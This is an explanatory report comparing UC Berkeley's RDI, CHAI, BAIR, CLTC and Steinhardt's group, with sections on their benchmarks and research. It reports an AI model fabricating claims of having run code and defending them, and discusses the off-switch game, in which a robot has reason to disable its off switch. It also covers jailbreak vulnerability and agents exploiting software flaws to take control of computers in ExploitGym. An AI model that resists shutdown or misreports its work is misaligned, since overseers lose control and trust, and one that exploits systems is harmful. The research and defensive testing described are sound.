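# Berkeley RDI and the other AI safety groups at UC Berkeley: CHAI, BAIR, CLTC and Jacob Steinhardt's group

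## What are RDI and the four groups it is compared with?

The Berkeley Center for Responsible, Decentralized Intelligence (RDI) is a research and teaching center at the University of California, Berkeley. It first worked on blockchain technology and decentralized finance, and now focuses mainly on AI agents, AI safety and AI security. Dawn Song, a computer security researcher, and Christine Parlour, a finance professor, co-direct it.

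Several other groups at Berkeley work on making AI safe. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, studies how to build machines that stay under human control. Berkeley AI Research (BAIR) is the umbrella lab for many of the university's AI faculty. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) runs a policy research program called the AI Security Initiative. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of statistics and computer science, has his own research group.

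### Basic terms

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually want. It can fail even without an attacker. For example, a system rewarded for a high score may find a way to get it without doing the task. AI security means protecting AI systems from attackers, and other systems from attackers who use AI. Schmidt Sciences' *Dawn Song* describes one of Song's projects, which is motivated by the worry that attackers can exploit flaws in AI-written code at great speed and scale. Song is developing tools that write a program together with a formal statement of its security requirements and a mathematical proof that it meets them.

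Security researchers usually begin with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. For an AI assistant that reads email, the attacker might be a stranger who wants the user's files and can only send a message. A defense that stops this stranger may be useless against an employee who can edit the assistant's instructions.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools such as a browser or a code editor. An agent asked to fix a bug reads the files, changes the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Each tool gives an attacker another possible way in, so agents are a natural subject for security researchers. Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. A well-known benchmark is MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions that Steinhardt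 helped design.

### RDI: from blockchains to AI agents

RDI's first subjects were blockchains and decentralized finance, or DeFi. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement without a central operator. DeFi is lending, trading and other financial services provided by programs on a blockchain instead of by banks.

The center has been active since the fall of 2021, according to *Building Responsible Decentralized AI* (2025), a blog post by the company Sandbox Labs AI about an event that RDI co-hosted. The post would be weak evidence by itself, but an early funder's announcement is consistent with the date. On February 2, 2022, the Algorand Foundation (2022), which promotes the Algorand blockchain, announced that it would support RDI's courses in blockchain and DeFi. In the same announcement, RDI's deputy director, Jocelyn Weber Phipps, called the center "new". Phipps also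 pointed to a free online course on DeFi, with thousands of students from more than 30 countries, and to the Berkeley Blockchain Xcelerator, a program that helps start-ups without taking a share in them.

Algorand also funded a joint center of RDI and Imperial College London. The Algorand Foundation lists the center's four research areas as blockchain scalability, privacy, responsible DeFi and regulatory compliance. The compliance research includes how privacy laws such as Europe's GDPR apply to a system that no single party runs.

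Parlour's field belongs to this first period. According to Luohan Academy's *Christine Parlour*, she holds a chair of finance and accounting at Berkeley's Haas School of Business and works on financial technology, digital payments and banking. Song's research spans both of the center's subjects, covering blockchains and the security of machine learning.

In September 2024, RDI was still recruiting with a description that barely mentioned AI. UC Berkeley's *RDI Specialist (6297U)*, a notice for a part-time job in communications and logistics, gave the center's purpose as advancing "decentralization and decentralized intelligence". It described a center with faculty and students from computer science, finance and economics, and law, and with three pillars: research, education, and community and entrepreneurship. Research topics ranged from scalability and privacy to the governance of decentralized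 systems. Part of the text repeats, almost word for word, what Phipps had told the Algorand Foundation two and a half years earlier, so RDI had probably reused an old description, and the notice is a poor guide to what the center was doing by then.

Other events show that RDI had already begun turning to AI. In August 2023 it held the *Future of Decentralization, AI, and Computing Summit*. It took a larger step in the fall of 2024, when it offered a free online course on agents built from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. RDI then hosted a hackathon tied to the course from October 21 to December 17, 2024, with more than $100,000 in prizes, according to Berkeley RDI's *Workshop with Google AI*.

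A year later the description had changed. On October 9, 2025, RDI opened a search for a researcher on AI safety in multi-agent systems. The notice, UC Berkeley's *Assistant Project Scientist* (2025), gives the center's purpose as advancing "AI and Agentic AI to empower a responsible digital economy". Its list of research areas starts with the foundations of agentic AI, followed by AI safety and security, applications of agents, AI for cybersecurity, and AI for writing programs and secure code. Decentralization technologies come last. The requirements do not mention blockchain, and the preferred candidate would have extensive experience in both AI safety and security and a doctorate related to either one.

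RDI has kept its focus on blockchains while adding AI, though AI is now the larger part of its public image. Berkeley RDI's *Summit on Decentralization & AI*, a set of slides for an event on August 3, 2025, still gives the center's mission as advancing decentralization, in nearly the same words as the 2024 notice. The slides describe RDI as a campus-wide center with 18 Berkeley faculty, plus affiliates elsewhere. RDI was also due to host the Science of Blockchain Conference over the following three days. The slides invite speakers to apply by June 8, so they are at least four months older than the October notice, which may explain some of the difference between the two. The difference in audience probably explains more, since RDI wrote the slides to attract sponsors from the blockchain world and the notice to attract an AI safety researcher.

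RDI's teaching and publicity also focus on agents. Its newsletter is now called *Agentic AI Weekly* and has over 62,000 subscribers. Its courses on agents had more than 32,000 registered learners by October 2025, and more than 40,000 by the time RDI announced its August 2026 summit. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Summit* lists two hosts for that event, the Berkeley center and a Responsible Decentralized Intelligence Foundation, so the RDI name now refers to more than one organization.

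The center is harder to separate from Song. ACTION, an AI research institute at UC Santa Barbara where Song is one of the lead investigators, presented the agents course in 2024 as something she had developed with a research scientist at Google DeepMind, while RDI counts the course as part of the center's teaching. Both descriptions are fair. The project on provably secure code is more clearly Song's than the center's. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, supports it through a 2025 senior fellowship that Song holds as a professor, even though secure code is also one of RDI's research areas. A shared topic is therefore weak evidence that a piece of Song's work belongs to the center.

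### CHAI

CHAI was founded in 2016 to work on AI safety. Its launch depended on one large grant from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016) records $5,555,550 over five years for a center under Russell, with colleagues at Berkeley, Cornell and the University of Michigan. Open Philanthropy hoped that an academic center would help establish AI safety as a field and make it easier for researchers to enter. It also forecast a 50 percent chance that after two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation among the funder's technical advisers.

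The same donor has provided most of CHAI's funding since then. By June 2022 it had given CHAI over $17.1 million, according to EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given nearly $780,000 and Effective Altruism Funds a little over $120,000. CHAI's other sponsors include the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute.

CHAI's *About* says that future machines may be more capable than people across a wide range of tasks, that people cannot predict the solutions such machines will find, and that some of those solutions could do irreversible harm. CHAI therefore wants to redirect AI research from machines that can achieve any objective they are given toward "provably beneficial systems", whose behavior researchers could show, by argument from stated assumptions, to be good for people. This is a program about alignment,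 and the problem it addresses is urgent even without an attacker.

CHAI is a research group spread over several universities. CHAI (2022) described a headquarters at Berkeley with branches at Michigan and Cornell. Mark Nitzberg is the executive director. CHAI's *Our People* lists a fairly small core of faculty and staff and a much larger number of affiliates, who are researchers connected with the center but outside that core. The affiliates include philosophers, economists, sociologists and lawyers as well as computer scientists. Song and Steinhardt are both affiliates.

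### BAIR

BAIR covers a much broader range of research than CHAI or RDI. It brings together Berkeley researchers in computer vision, machine learning, language processing, planning and robotics, and has over two dozen faculty and more than a hundred graduate students, according to AIhub's *BAIR blog*. The roboticist Anca Dragan helped found the lab and sits on its steering committee. Pieter Abbeel, who also works on robot learning, is a co-director, according to an undated profile from AIX Ventures, an investment firm in which he is a partner.

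Safety is one of BAIR's many interests. "Human-compatible AI" is one of the themes that cut across the lab's fields, and BAIR (2026) listed AI safety alongside robotics, reasoning, computer vision and AI for science and healthcare when introducing that year's doctoral graduates. Some of the lab's support comes from industry. BAIR created the BAIR Open Research Commons, a program in which company researchers work with students and faculty under an agreement meant to keep the research open. Microsoft Research is one of the partners.

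### CLTC and the AI Security Initiative

CLTC is a cybersecurity center in Berkeley's School of Information. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation made the founding gift in November 2014, and the center gives 2015 as its founding year. Most of its work has little to do with AI safety. CLTC's *An Eye on the Future 2023 Annual Report* covers student clinics that give free security help to nonprofits, a conference on the cyber defense of Taiwan and an arts contest. The report lists funders including Google, Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the Omidyar Network and the Future of Life Institute, which also sponsors CHAI. Ann Cleaveland is the executive director.

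The relevant part of CLTC is the AI Security Initiative, which began in 2019. Despite its name, it works on managing a broad range of AI risks in the public interest, not just those posed by attackers. Its staff study how to anticipate and measure these risks, write guidance for developers and policymakers, and take part in the bodies that set AI standards.

The AI Security Initiative's leadership has changed recently. Jessica Newman was program director in 2023, and *Jessica Newman*, an older profile from the Washington think tank CNAS, still gives her that title. The post was open by early 2026, when UC Berkeley's *Program Director, AI Security Initiative (5219C)* set March 17 as the first date for reviewing applications. Nada Madkour, a specialist in AI standards and risk management, now describes herself as the director. Her profile has no date, but she most likely took over from Newman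 through that search. The director is to spend a fifth of the time finding and securing outside money to fund the program.

In 2022 the initiative founded the AI Policy Hub with the CITRIS Policy Lab, a technology policy group within a University of California research institute. The Hub trains graduate students to develop rules and policy for AI. CITRIS announced that the first group of students would start that fall. The second group, in 2023, had six students, whose topics included deception by language models and publicly checkable proofs that an AI system is fair.

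### Jacob Steinhardt's group and Transluce

Steinhardt's group, a professor and his students, is the smallest of the five. It aims to make machine learning systems reliable and aligned with human values. This includes making them robust, so that they keep working when their inputs change or an adversary tampers with them, and the group is therefore interested in security as well as alignment. Open Philanthropy has recommended $2,587,634 over three years to buy the lab computing power that other Berkeley researchers can also use.

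Steinhardt is now also co-founder and chief executive of Transluce, which MATS's *Jacob Steinhardt* describes as a nonprofit lab building open technology for understanding the most advanced AI systems. Transluce is separate from UC Berkeley, and its work should not count as the university's. Steinhardt has kept his professorship. SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt* (2025) and Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt* both list him as an associate professor, and LawZero's *Jacob Steinhardt* says he runs the Berkeley group while heading Transluce.

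### Five different kinds of body

| Group | Kind of body | Who leads it | Who belongs to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RDI | Campus-wide center | Dawn Song and Christine Parlour | Faculty from several departments, and affiliates |
| CHAI | Research group across several universities | Stuart Russell | Core faculty, staff and students, and many affiliates |
| BAIR | Umbrella lab | Pieter Abbeel is a co-director | AI faculty and their graduate students |
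| AI Security Initiative | Policy program inside CLTC | Nada Madkour | Research staff, fellows and student researchers |
| Steinhardt's group | One professor's group | Jacob Steinhardt | His students and other researchers |

The five are different kinds of bodies, so one person can belong to several. A professor can direct RDI while being a member of BAIR and an affiliate of CHAI. Steinhardt runs his own group and is also a BAIR member and a CHAI affiliate.

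## Which people, papers and events connect them?

Most of the ties between RDI and the other groups are personal ones, through Song's own students, co-authors and affiliations. A tie is institutional when RDI itself organizes an event, pays for a project, or appears on a paper as an author's affiliation. Dates help to tell the two apart. RDI has been active only since the fall of 2021, so a paper that Song published in 2020 cannot be RDI's work, even if it fits what the center does now.

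### Shared members

CHAI lists Song and Steinhardt as affiliates rather than core faculty. Song's entry describes her work on software security, cryptography, blockchains and machine learning but doesn't mention RDI, so the tie is between Song and CHAI rather than between the two centers. Song (2023) introduced herself as a director of RDI who was "also affiliated with the CHAI and BAIR" in *Challenges for AI Safety in Adversarial Settings*, a talk about attacks on AI systems at a workshop that December. The talk is on the website of FAR AI, a safety research organization whose founder, Adam Gleave, had been a doctoral student at CHAI until that year.

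Affiliation with CHAI is weak evidence that someone does research with Russell's group. The affiliates include professors in Brussels and Paris, a political scientist who has retired from teaching, and the writer Brian Christian.

CHAI and BAIR have much closer ties, which do not depend on Song, and people who work on alignment at Berkeley commonly belong to both. Mark Nitzberg is executive director of CHAI and head of strategic outreach for BAIR. CHAI's core faculty includes Anca Dragan, who helped found BAIR; Pieter Abbeel, a co-director of BAIR; and Emma Pierson, who lists both groups as affiliations. Several of CHAI's doctoral students also describe themselves as BAIR students.

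CHAI is also linked to CLTC through Brandie Nonnecke, a CHAI affiliate. She is the founding director of the CITRIS Policy Lab and a co-director of the AI Policy Hub, which the lab set up with CLTC's AI Security Initiative. This tie is personal too, and it does not involve RDI. Nonnecke's posts may have changed, because CHAI does not keep every biography up to date. One still places a Berkeley professor at Cornell.

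### Dan Hendrycks's thesis

Dan Hendrycks, who now directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, is the strongest link between Song, Steinhardt and CHAI. He names Song and Steinhardt as his doctoral advisers, and CHAI lists him among its alumni as a doctoral student from 2018 to 2022.

Hendrycks's 2022 thesis, *Machine Learning Safety*, lists Steinhardt as committee chair and Song as co-chair. The other members were the Berkeley philosopher Niko Kolodny and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich. Kolodny is also a CHAI affiliate, so three of the four committee members are now on CHAI's list, though none of them is core faculty there.

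The thesis divides the safety of machine learning into reliability and alignment. Reliability means that a system still achieves its intended goal when something new happens or an adversary interferes, so it covers both attacks, which are Song's specialty, and accidents such as bad weather in front of a camera. Seven of its papers are about reliability and two are about alignment, and a long list of open problems follows them.

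Hendrycks usually built a test first and looked for improvements afterward. For example, he and Dietterich made ImageNet-C, which applies 75 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and snow, to a standard set of photographs. Researchers train a model on clean pictures and then measure how well it performs on the damaged ones. Because the types of damage are fixed in advance, researchers can't choose only the ones that suit their own method.

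Song and Steinhardt co-authored much of this work. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which became the last main chapter of the thesis, cites six papers that Hendrycks, Song and Steinhardt wrote together with others. One of them, *The Many Faces of Robustness*, tests image models on sculptures, origami and other renditions of familiar objects, and on pictures from different places, years and cameras. The three also worked together on the paper that introduced MATH, a mathematics benchmark, which is not among the six, so they have at least seven joint papers. These are ties between professors who shared a student. RDI was not yet active when the three best-known papers came out, and it was still mainly a blockchain center when Hendrycks submitted the thesis.

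### MMLU

Those three papers introduced MMLU, ETHICS and MATH. MMLU responded to a concern that language tests were becoming too easy for models. The best models had overtaken people on a popular test called GLUE within a year of its release in 2018, and they overtook people on its harder successor almost as quickly. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) set out to test how much specialized knowledge models had gained from their training text. Students collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law.

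Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25 percent. The researchers gave the model up to five solved examples from the same subject, then a new question. The model's answer was whichever letter from A to D it gave the highest probability. The score is the percentage of correct answers.

Most models of the time did little better than guessing. Three smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, scored between 24.9 and 26.0 percent, while the largest version scored 43.9 percent. UnifiedQA, a smaller model with extra training on other sets of questions, did best with 48.9 percent. UnifiedQA and the largest GPT-3 both beat online workers with no special expertise, who scored 34.5 percent.

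The researchers estimated that experts would score 89.8 percent. They used the 95th percentile of real test-takers where exam results existed and an educated guess where they did not, so the figure is less certain than it looks.

Two of the weaknesses they found concern safety. Both models did badly on questions about law and morality, and GPT-3's confidence could differ from its accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points. Still, MMLU mainly measures what models know, and Hendrycks did not make it a chapter of the thesis.

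### ETHICS

ETHICS is closer to CHAI's subject. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) built it to measure whether a language model can predict ordinary moral judgments, and described it in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. Song and Steinhardt wrote the paper with Andrew Critch, a part-time research scientist at CHAI, and others. They thank Rohin Shah, who finished a doctorate at CHAI that year, in the acknowledgments. The paper lists Song's affiliation only as UC Berkeley. The National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund funded the work.

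The benchmark has more than 130,000 examples in five parts: justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. In the part on duties, a model might have to judge whether an excuse is reasonable. For example, "But the neighbors don't walk their dog" is not a reasonable excuse for refusing a request to walk the dog. The researchers wanted clear cases rather than dilemmas, so they paid online workers to write the scenarios, had other workers relabel them, and threw out those that caused disagreement. Longer stories came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong, and the researchers kept only those with at least 100 votes and at least 95 percent agreement.

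In the commonsense morality part, the score is the share of correct answers. For justice, duties and virtues, the examples come in small groups, and the model gets credit only if it answers every example in a group correctly. The chance of guessing four yes-or-no answers correctly is (1/2)⁴, or about 6 percent.

For well-being, the model gives each scenario *s* a number *U(s)*, which stands for how pleasant the scenario is. If people prefer *s*₁ to *s*₂, the model is right when *U(s*₁*)* > *U(s*₂*)*. The researchers trained the models by minimizing

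−log σ(*U(s*₁*)* − *U(s*₂*)*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

This quantity is close to zero when the model rates the better scenario far above the worse one, and grows large when the model ranks them in the wrong order. Only the order counts toward the score, because people can say which of two events is worse much more easily than they can rate either one with a number.

The researchers also made a hard test set, from which they removed examples that a model could answer from superficial cues. The table shows average scores on MMLU and ETHICS, in percent.

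| Model | MMLU | ETHICS, normal test | ETHICS, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 27.1 | 71.0 | 47.9 |
| GPT-3 (largest) | 43.9 | 39.3 | 32.3 |

GPT-3 scored far higher than the much smaller ALBERT on MMLU but far lower on ETHICS, probably because ALBERT had been trained on tens of thousands of ETHICS examples, while GPT-3 had only a few in its prompt. ALBERT's score on the normal test is therefore weaker evidence of moral understanding than it seems, and its 23-point drop on the hard test suggests that it relied partly on superficial patterns.

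The models' ratings of scenarios were sometimes absurd. RoBERTa-large rated winning $100,000 slightly above winning $101,000. It also rated the death of everyone on Earth as better than being in a severe car accident.

Russell helped to develop a different approach, inverse reinforcement learning, which he and Andrew Ng described in 2000. In it, a machine works out what someone wants from how that person behaves. ETHICS instead uses written judgments, which can cover many more situations than a researcher could observe. But it tests only whether a model can predict what people would think, and a model could do this perfectly and still behave badly.

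Hendrycks accepted this point, and the second alignment paper in the thesis, *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, tries to close the gap. The researchers labeled morally important events in the source code of old text adventure games. AI agents then played the games. A separate model, trained on ETHICS, helped filter out harmful actions, so the agents did less needless damage.

ETHICS also depends on the judgments of its writers, who were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. Indian annotators agreed with its commonsense morality labels 93.9 percent of the time, which is high but leaves some room for cultural differences, even on questions chosen to be uncontroversial.

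### MATH

Hendrycks, Song, Steinhardt and others introduced MATH in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). The dataset has 12,500 high school competition problems in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. Geometry diagrams are written as drawing code so that text-only models can use them.

The model has to produce the final answer, such as 2/3, rather than choose from a list of options. A program then puts the answer into a standard form and checks whether it exactly matches the correct one. This makes lucky guesses rare and scoring easy, but a model gets full credit for a right answer even if its reasoning is faulty, and none for a good argument with a slip in the last line. The first models solved fewer than one problem in ten.

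### Where the benchmarks stand now

MMLU and MATH are now so easy that they no longer separate the leading models. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) ranks benchmarks by how useful they still are, based partly on how well they distinguish between models and how widely developers use them. Neither MMLU nor MATH is in its top ten. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, ranks first. Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety made it with the company Scale AI.

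In mathematics, researchers have moved from competition problems to research problems. *CrowdMath* (2026), for example, collects discussions in which mathematicians work on open problems. It argues that a final answer reveals little about how mathematical progress happens, a criticism that also applies to MATH.

The design of ETHICS has lasted better than its usefulness as a test of the best models. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset, has the same five categories, with nearly 20,000 examples each for virtue and commonsense morality.

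### Joint work since 2022

Joint papers by Song and Steinhardt from 2023 onward are hard to find. Hendrycks, who was the main reason the two professors wrote together, had graduated by then. Most of their known joint work therefore predates RDI's interest in AI safety.

Song continued to work with Hendrycks. In the December 2023 talk, Song described a project on "representation engineering" that Hendrycks had led. The researchers studied a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer, and found directions in them that help show whether the model is being honest. They could also change the model's behavior by shifting its activations along these directions. Hendrycks, a CHAI alumnus, was no longer at Berkeley, so the project connected him and Song but was not a collaboration between the two centers.

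Song's most visible recent tie to CHAI's core faculty is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), a policy paper that Russell, Abbeel and Dragan also signed. Papers and events shared by RDI and CLTC are even harder to find. This is a little surprising, since both centers have a background in security, but CLTC's AI staff mostly write guidance and standards.

### The Agentic AI Summits

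RDI's clearest institutional role is organizing events. It has held two large summits on AI agents at Berkeley, in August 2025 and August 2026. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Summit 2025 Livestream* presented the first as a way to build partnerships between communities. More than 2,000 people came and over 40,000 watched online.

The 2026 summit was more than twice as large. Berkeley RDI counted about 5,000 people on site, 100,000 online viewers and 200 speakers on four stages. As the organizer, it has an interest in reporting large numbers, but *You cannot send an AI agent to jail* (Sadki, 2026), an attendee's account, also puts the crowd at close to 5,000, from more than 1,500 companies and 250 universities.

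Both events were mainly about building and selling agents, with safety as one topic among several. *From Demos to Deployment* (2025), one attendee's notes on that year's event, is largely about what companies need before they can rely on agents: cheaper hardware, common standards, built-in evaluation and secure controls. The 2026 program grouped AI safety with evaluation and the basic abilities of agents, next to robotics, finance and legal applications. After the event, RDI listed AI safety among the ten topics and sessions that had drawn the most interest.

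Most of the speakers came from industry. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Summit 2026* names 52, and only five are listed with a post at Berkeley: Song, the professors Ion Stoica and Sergey Levine, the university's chancellor and a dean. The other 47 represent companies and investment firms. Stoica and Levine were also advertised as speakers for the 2025 summit in *Agentic AI Summit 8/2 UC Berkeley* (rdi_berkeley, 2025), a post on the forum Hacker News. Levine, who works on robot learning, is also a member of BAIR, but this is a weak link between the summits and that lab because he is listed as a professor and co-founder of a robotics company, and BAIR is not a host.

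By the time of the 2026 summit, Song was also vice president of AI research at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and RDI listed this title alongside her Berkeley ones. When she discussed at the summit how improvements in coding also make models better at hacking, she could have been speaking as a professor, as RDI's co-director or as a Meta executive.

The 52 names do not include Steinhardt or any of CHAI's core faculty. The list leaves out about three-quarters of the speakers, so some of these researchers may still have spoken. If they did, RDI did not use their names to attract an audience, although it used the names of investors and the heads of start-ups.

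## How does RDI's technical research differ from the others'?

RDI's safety researchers mostly study attackers, while CHAI and Steinhardt's group more often study how a system can do harm when nobody is attacking it. The distinction is not always clear, though, and some of RDI's newest work also looks at harm without an attacker.

### Song's argument about attackers

In the December 2023 talk, Song told other safety researchers that attackers always follow new technology, and sometimes lead it. They have more reason to attack AI as it controls more systems, and they can do more damage by misusing it as it becomes more capable. Song concluded that researchers should design safety measures to withstand deliberate attacks. For example, a model that refuses dangerous requests from ordinary users is not safe if a determined user can easily get around the refusal.

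Much of the evidence came from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. Researchers had found them for essentially every task and type of model in deep learning, and some also worked in the physical world. The Science Museum in London has objects from Song's experiments in its permanent collection. Song added that attacks had advanced much faster than defenses, and that no effective general defense existed.

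Song also cited *DecodingTrust* (2023), a study she had contributed to, which compared OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxic language, privacy, fairness and robustness. GPT-4 usually did better on standard tests but was more vulnerable to prompts written to get around its safety training, possibly because it followed misleading instructions more precisely. A company that had tested only ordinary use could therefore have chosen the more vulnerable model for a setting where people would try to attack it.

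Both models are long out of date, but the result still supports Song's general point that a model can improve in ordinary conditions while getting worse under attack. Security is only part of safety, however, because a system could resist every attacker and still do harm if its designers gave it the wrong objective.

### CHAI and the off-switch game

CHAI starts from the problem that a machine may be given the wrong objective. Its researchers study assistance games, mathematical models in which a machine serves a person whose goals it does not fully know. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, all then at Berkeley, describes one of the simplest.

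The paper addresses an old worry that powerful machines would resist being turned off. A robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even if it wasn't designed to preserve itself. The game shows when the robot no longer has that reason.

A robot can take an action that is worth *U* to a person. The robot does not know *U*, but it assigns a probability to each possible value, and its goal is to do what is best for the person. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait for the person to either allow the action or turn the robot off.

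Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The choices are then worth:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching off: 0
- waiting for a person who knows what the action is worth: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the person will stop the action in the harmful case and allow it in the good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If the person always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that the action could turn out either good or bad. The gain over the best alternative is

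Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] · P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · P(*U* < 0) }.

In the example, the first term is 6 and the second is 8, so the gain is 6. The gain falls to zero as the robot becomes certain about *U*, because it then learns nothing from the person's answer. CHAI's researchers therefore want machines to remain unsure of their objectives.

The result also depends on the person's judgment. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. To model milder human error, the researchers assume that the person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 10, waiting is still worth about 3.4 in the example above, because this person makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. But if the person's answer has nothing to do with *U*, the robot gains nothing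 by waiting. Waiting for an answer decided by a coin flip would be worth −1, which is worse than switching off.

The paper has no attacker. The following extension is an original illustration and not part of it. Suppose that with probability *q* an attacker forges the person's answer, and approves the action only when it is harmful. A forged answer is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−20) = −8, so waiting is now worth

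(1 − *q*) × 6 + *q* × (−8) = 6 − 14*q*.

This is below zero once *q* exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43, and the robot would then do better to switch itself off than to ask. If a faulty connection instead replaced the person's answer with a coin flip, asking would stay worthwhile until the fault occurred about 86 percent of the time. The attacker needs to interfere only half as often because every forged answer is wrong, compared with half of the coin flips.

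The forgery rate at which waiting becomes worse than switching off depends on the stakes. It is 43 percent when the harmful case is worth −20. If the harmful case were worth −200, waiting would be worth 6 − 86*q*, and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent. A robot that didn't know about the attacker would keep asking even above that rate, because it would still expect to gain 6.

Even a robot with the right attitude to its objective needs a secure way to receive messages from the person it serves. Building one is the kind of security problem Song works on. But a protected off switch is little use if the robot has a reason to disable it.

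### Steinhardt's group and BAIR

Steinhardt's agenda includes robustness, reward hacking and human oversight of large models. Robustness is closest to Song's work and was the main subject of the thesis she and Steinhardt co-supervised. Reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended, is closer to CHAI's concerns. Oversight is hard because models now produce far more text than people can read, and some of it is beyond the reader's expertise.

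For example, Transluce, the nonprofit that Steinhardt leads, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025. The model often claimed to have run code that it had no means of running, and when challenged it tended to defend the claim with more fabrications. Transluce used AI agents to question the model and to help look for patterns in the conversations. It didn't have to attack the model to elicit these false claims. Transluce was studying the behavior of an existing model, unlike CHAI's theoretical work on how a well-designed machine would behave.

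BAIR is too broad to have a position in this debate. Most of its research aims to make AI work better, which can improve safety indirectly, for instance by making a robot better at handling unfamiliar objects. Some of its members have also done important alignment research, as Dragan and Abbeel did in the off-switch paper.

### RDI's tests of hacking ability

RDI's recent technical work is mostly benchmarks for AI agents, and the best-known ones measure how well agents can find and exploit software flaws. These benchmarks extend Song's argument from attacks on AI, which DecodingTrust covered, to attacks that use AI.

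*CyberGym* (2025) evaluates AI agents on 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. An agent receives a program's code and a written description of a flaw, and must produce a test that shows the flaw exists. At publication, the best agents succeeded about 20 percent of the time. The work also uncovered 34 previously unreported flaws and 18 incomplete earlier repairs, so the benchmark was directly useful to defenders.

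Agents improved quickly. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had scored 83.1 percent on CyberGym, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a blog post by the security company depthfirst. The post urges the industry to move on to harder tests, which Song's group had already begun to do. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version with 920 flaws from 139 projects, in which agents have to find a flaw, demonstrate it and then repair it.

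*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can go beyond demonstrating a flaw and use it to take control of a computer. It uses 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Each test computer holds a secret value that an agent can read only by running code without permission. To succeed, the agent has to obtain this value by using the flaw it was given. Two AI judges check whether it used that flaw. In a sample of 58 attempts, one judge agreed with human experts every time and the other agreed 56 times.

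The researchers gave each agent two hours per task. They first turned off the standard defenses that make flaws harder to exploit, then turned them back on and reran the tasks the agents had solved.

| Model | Successes, defenses off | Flags obtained by any route, defenses off | Successes, defenses on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
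| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |

The best model succeeded on about 17 percent of the tasks. Standard defenses stopped most but not all of the attacks, and the two strongest models kept some ability even against the Linux kernel, where the others had almost none. The comparison between those two is not perfectly even, because Anthropic ran the Mythos trials itself (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*) and Mythos received an extra file of instructions (Wang and colleagues).

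Berkeley RDI reported in its newsletter that Mythos, the strongest model, went from 127 successes to 204 when its time limit was raised from two hours to six, with no sign of leveling off. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped improving after about half an hour. A short test can therefore greatly understate what a patient attacker could do with a strong model. The 127 is lower than the 157 in the table, probably because the six-hour experiment was a separate run.

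In November 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 48.5 percent for GPT-6 Cyber, compared with 32.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Cyber, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The rise from 17 percent is large for six months, but it isn't an exact measure of progress because OpenAI ran these tests itself and may have used a different time limit.

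ExploitGym also offers some evidence on defenses, which Song had described as lagging badly. The main tests ran with the companies' safety filters off, under programs for approved researchers. When the researchers turned OpenAI's filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked every attempt, 88 percent of them before the agent had used any tools. This is encouraging, but the agents used the benchmark's ordinary instructions, with no attempt to disguise the request. By Song's standard, the filters still have to block disguised requests too.

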